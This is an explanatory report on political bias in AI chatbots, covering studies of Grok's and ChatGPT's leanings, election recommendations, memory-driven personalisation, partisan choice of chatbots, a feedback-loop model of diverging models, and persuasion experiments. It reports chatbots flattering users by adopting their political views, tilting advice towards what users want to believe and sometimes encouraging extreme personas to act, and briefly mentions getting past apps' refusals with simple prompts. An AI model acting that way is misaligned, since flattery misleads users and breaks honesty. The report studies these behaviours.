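|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | January 2025, Grok Beta | Free text and quizzes | Moderately left, but second least biased |
| Free Systems | Summer 2025 | Open answers, rated by readers | Most left-slanted major model |
| Brookings | Autumn 2025 | Two quizzes | Further right than before on the Political Compass, left on Pew's quiz |
| Stray and colleagues | 2026, Grok 4.1 | Open answers, rated by readers | No lean on average |
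| The Decoder | June 2026, Grok 4.3 | Open answers, sorted by argument | More often left than right |
| Bot Mutiny | October 2026, Grok 4.7 | Picking a candidate, with web search | Republican in 92% of picks |

Part of the explanation is that versions of Grok differ. The New York Times put the same questions to the versions released in May and July 2025, and the July version gave answers further to the right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy.

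An average over many topics can also come out left, right or neutral depending on which topics the researchers include, because Grok doesn't lean the same way on all of them. Stray and colleagues found that its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. In the Post's test, Grok argued only the right-leaning side on trans rights, which is Musk's position.

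Web search seems to account for much of the midterm result. Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts on X in 41%, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh then turned search off for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. Grok refused to choose in 27 of them and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. 林 reports that when Grok had the names but no search in the full set of races, it refused all three times in 441 of 479.

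Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is built into the model and that Grok's comes from what it looks up. That is plausible, but the follow-up changed two things at once, one of which was to list the candidates. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra input that Convovo had not written and could not read. Grok also doesn't always search the same way. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when voters asked about the Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times.

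Convovo reached both models through the API, the interface that developers use to build products. Consumer apps add the company's own instructions and safeguards, and both apps declined to name a candidate when Convovo asked. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and that a developer test that demands a recommendation does not reflect what its users see. That is a fair objection to using the 97% to describe ChatGPT. But Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. The preference remains even when the apps refuse to name a candidate, and it could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in a race.

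### Answers that depend on the user

All these tests compare chatbots with each other, but political sycophancy would make a single chatbot give different answers to users with different politics.

The most realistic evidence comes from a Princeton study of people's own accounts, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026). In the last four days before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the person's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, and the repeats let the researchers subtract that ordinary variation. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans)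 without being told whether memory was on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. The researchers estimated that a similar effect, 0.12 standard deviations, was roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasised. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, which supports OpenAI's reply to Convovo.

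A small average can hide larger changes for individuals. With memory off, ChatGPT gave a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy an answer that the judges rated 0. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. The results are preliminary and may understate personalisation, because a chatbot often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

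Studies with simulated users find much more adaptation to the user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) used AI-written personas that never stated their ideology but made it clear over several turns about immigration, election integrity or vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

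Timoneda's audit, which appeared in September 2026, shows that companies handle political flattery differently. It covered 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers, and Timoneda registered the plan in advance. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so any system that held back on politics was still capable of flattery.

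On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted the user's view, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not adopt the conservatives' position. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, whereas an older version, Grok 3, had accommodated both sides. Grok was also the only system that went on to accommodate users on gun control, which they had not mentioned before. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

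The gap between these results and Princeton's has several likely causes. Simulated users are written to express a political identity, and they do so in the same conversation as the question, whereas a real person's history with ChatGPT may be mostly recipes and spreadsheets, with few clues to how they vote. The scripted users in Timoneda's audit also pushed for a personal opinion, while many of the Princeton questions asked for information, such as where the candidates stood on corruption, which left less to agree or disagree with. The studies also measured different things. A chatbot that endorses a persona's view of abortion has plainly accommodated it, while the Princeton judges looked for changes of emphasis in answers that rarely took a side.

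The field audit is therefore the better guide to the answers most people get when they ask ChatGPT about an election. The simulations are more relevant to someone who spends an evening arguing with it about immigration, because the Princeton questions came from a fixed list rather than from a conversation like that.

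## Whether people choose chatbots by party, and what could follow

Polls about AI companies show that Democrats distrust them more than Republicans do, even though conservatives have led the campaign against "woke AI". In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, which ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible brands, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was 1 point in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's was only 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

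Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pew's February survey. Among Democrats, 65% lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 53% of Republicans. Two years earlier, the parties had hardly differed. Their views of the government changed more. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The timing suggests that people were reacting more to the change of president and Trump's support for the industry than to anything chatbots told them.

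A person can like OpenAI and still think ChatGPT leans left. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party, though most people in the comparison group had no strong opinion about its politics. Democrats are therefore warier of the companies, while Republicans are more likely to distrust ChatGPT's answers.

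### Party and the choice of chatbot

Hardly any good data exist on which chatbot brands Democrats and Republicans use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use some chatbot, but their report breaks down individual brands by age and sex, not by party. *Who Knows Generative AI*, by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions, reports that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans are familiar with ChatGPT. Those figures don't cover the brands most likely to divide people, and they measure familiarity rather than use.

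The closest thing to a record of people's real choices between chatbots comes from X, where users can tag either Grok or Perplexity's chatbot to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million of these requests. The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Both chatbots were available on the same site, so the makeup of X's user base doesn't fully explain the difference. But people who tag a chatbot in a public argument are unusual, and probably more partisan than people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks like finding a recipe.

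An experiment by Michael Heseltine and colleagues offers the clearest evidence that party affects which chatbot people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. The 1,884 American participants judged answers from four AI systems, some with brand names showing and others with neutral labels. They later chose a model for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The party gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one.

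The partisan gap was wider when participants could earn money, even though the money gave them a reason to ignore politics and choose the most accurate model. The money may not have widened the gap, because by then participants had had time to form a favourite. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply a return rate of about 77% for people who saw brand names and 65% for those who saw only labels, so brand names seem to add some loyalty.

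A 20-point gap still leaves a lot of overlap between the parties. The experiment put four models side by side, but in everyday life many people use whatever their employer pays for or their phone came with. The preference for Claude among Democrats is also hard to reconcile with the Axios Harris poll, in which the two parties rated Anthropic almost equally. The experiment shows that people will sort by party when choosing is easy, but it didn't measure how many have done so in everyday life.

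The political effect of such sorting also depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics. In a Pew survey of 5,273 people, 8% of adults said in mid-October that they were asking chatbots for information about the 2026 election (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Even if all of them had picked a chatbot by party, they would be about half as numerous as the 17% of Americans with a partisan diet of television news. But the estimate depends on the question asked. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey by the Carter Center and a partner that found 40% had used AI for election information.

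Neither Democrats nor Republicans are keen on using AI to help them choose candidates. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said they were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March survey of 1,000 people, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. That difference is too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

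### The centrifugal alignment spiral

Törnberg and colleagues argue that if users sort by party, the chatbots themselves could also move apart politically, in a feedback loop they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

The loop starts when Republicans and Democrats favour different chatbots, perhaps because of a small difference in the answers. Each company then fine-tunes its model on feedback from its own users. A mostly Republican audience rewards answers that Republicans like, so the model moves to the right, even if the company doesn't want a partisan product. This attracts more Republicans and puts off Democrats, so the next round of feedback comes from an audience further to the right. A rival model with a mostly Democratic audience moves to the left in the same way.

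The researchers tested whether lopsided feedback changes a model by training two copies of each of three openly available models on 500 survey questions that divide the parties. Simulated users gave the feedback, and 90% of them were Democrats for one copy and 90% were Republicans for the other. Each simulated user preferred whichever of the model's sample answers had the most support in that user's party, according to Pew surveys.

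The copies then answered 160 divisive questions that they had not trained on. On average over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of the questions, those of GPT-OSS-20B on 21% and those of Mistral-7B on 12%. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. Qwen's copies differed even on whole policy areas that the researchers had left out of the training. Among those areas, Mistral's copies differed in a consistent political direction mainly on economics and welfare.

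These percentages overstate the political distance between the two copies, because they count every difference, including random ones and some in the unexpected direction. A stricter measure subtracts each chosen answer's support among Republicans from its support among Democrats, then compares the two copies' averages. On this measure, the figures the researchers used in their simulation imply a gap of only about 2 to 5 percentage points. Gentler training had less effect, and the copies of Qwen and Mistral then disagreed on 3–4% of questions.

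Mixing the audiences' feedback prevented most of the divergence. In a test on an even smaller model, with one run per condition, copies trained only on their own audience's feedback disagreed on 31.9% of questions. The rate fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did.

Those tests cover a single round of training. To see what might happen over many rounds, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models, all placed on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model appeals less to a user the further away it is on this line. After users choose, each model moves according to this rule:

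new position = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *z* is the model's current position and *f* is the average feedback from the users who chose it. The number *η* (eta) sets how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and *λ* (lambda) sets how strongly something else, such as a company's neutrality policy, pulls it back towards zero.

Suppose a model starts slightly right of centre, at *z* = 0.05, and its users average *f* = 0.25. With *η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01, the feedback moves it right by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the pull to the centre moves it back by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Its new position is 0.0595.

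If the audience never changed, the model would stop where the two pulls balance, at *ηf*/(*η* + *λ*), or about 0.21. If *λ* equaled *η*, it would stop halfway to its audience, at 0.125. The spiral arises because each small move to the right brings in users who are further right, which raises *f*.

In the simulation, tiny initial differences between the models grew and lasted. A model's starting position almost completely determined where it finished relative to the others (the correlation was 0.974), so a chatbot could become the Republican one because of a small early accident. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, so that none learned from its own audience, most of the divergence disappeared.

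But the spiral happens only if users care enough about politics and models respond strongly enough to feedback. The researchers could not directly measure how much users care, because a 19.9-point party gap could come from users who are very sensitive to tiny political differences or from less sensitive users who see bigger ones. Their main simulation assumes a sensitivity near the top of the plausible range. Across the whole range, the models drifted apart in some realistic cases but not in others.

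The tests differ from the market in bigger ways. No real chatbot is known to have an audience as lopsided as 90 to 10, the models were small, and the simulated users all followed their party's majority. Törnberg and colleagues also did not test whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose accordingly. They offer no evidence that deployed products learn this way, since companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

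For the largest chatbots, the spiral looks unlikely for now. ChatGPT probably has plenty of users from both parties, so its feedback is fairly mixed, and OpenAI's public commitment to neutrality should act like a larger *λ*. Readers' general preference for unslanted answers also makes the spiral less likely. A smaller chatbot with a political reputation, such as Grok, is more likely to fall into it.

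Personalisation could weaken the spiral without ending the division. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that named each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of questions, while Qwen did so on only 3–4%. In the main test, Mistral's separate copies had diverged least and Qwen's most. A model that can tailor its answers to each party may therefore shift less as a whole, though this is a guess based on one run per model.

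A theoretical economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, examines who loses when an AI tailors its answers like this. It assumes an AI that has more information than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so its advice tilts towards what the user wants to believe. Users who don't expect the tilt mistake flattery for information. Those who do expect it can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice follows the facts less closely.

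### Whether chatbots can change minds across party lines

Chatbots could instead give people of both parties the same facts and change some minds. Much of the optimism about this dates from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues, which found that models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". It also cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Chatbots can evidently change beliefs, but the direction depends on what the company or user has told them to argue and on whether their facts are right.

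Biased chatbots can also sway people who don't share the bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

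Results were less consistent in the other task, which covered obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative version did not increase Republicans' support for conservative causes, probably because they already supported them. The liberal version increased support for liberal causes no more than the neutral version, which itself moved both parties to the left. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and few people have firm views on covenant marriage, so the experiment is a poor guide to how far a chatbot could shift someone's views on abortion. It does suggest that one biased chatbot with a mixed audience would move both parties in the same direction, while two chatbots with opposite biases and separate audiences would move them apart.

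Such a separation may divide people less on facts than on opinions. He and colleagues built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, apart from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and they told each one to reflect its side's ideology. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, checked some with each chatbot, and rated them again. When the chatbots were right, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points on average and trust in false ones fell by 0.78. A chatbot from the other side reduced trust in false headlines just as well as one from the participant's own side, but it was somewhat less convincing when it confirmed a true headline that the participant found politically unwelcome.

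In the second experiment, 293 people chose their own chatbot. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The fact-checks worked about as well as before, so people who had chosen a chatbot from their own side still accepted its corrections.

That result depends on the chatbots being accurate. Both were right about most headlines, partly because they had to cite a professional fact-checker where possible. A commercial partisan chatbot has no such obligation. When the chatbots wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about one point, as much as it rose when they were right.

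These chatbots also had no famous owner. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' reactions divided by party when they knew a check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity, which has a much weaker political image.

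DiGiuseppe and Robison directly tested how a political reputation affects a chatbot's influence. Their 2,144 participants each believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. Among people who got no warning, agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% reversed their view completely.

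Other participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi. It reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and only 22.1% of the people who saw it reversed their view. People shown this version wrote more and argued back more, and afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

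Fisher and colleagues had found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were persuaded about as much as those who didn't, which seems to conflict with this result. But their participants had to notice the bias themselves, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warning at random, and it concerned the participant's own party. A message that accused AI of bias in no particular direction reduced persuasion significantly less, so the suspicion that the chatbot favors the other side seems to be what matters.

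Almost three-quarters of ChatGPT's effect remained even after the strongest warning. But the warning was a single short message, and nobody has tested what would happen if people heard it for years from politicians they trust. It reduced ChatGPT's effect on Democrats at least as much as on Republicans. If only one party's leaders keep repeating the warning, their supporters will benefit less from accurate corrections, even if both parties use the same chatbot.
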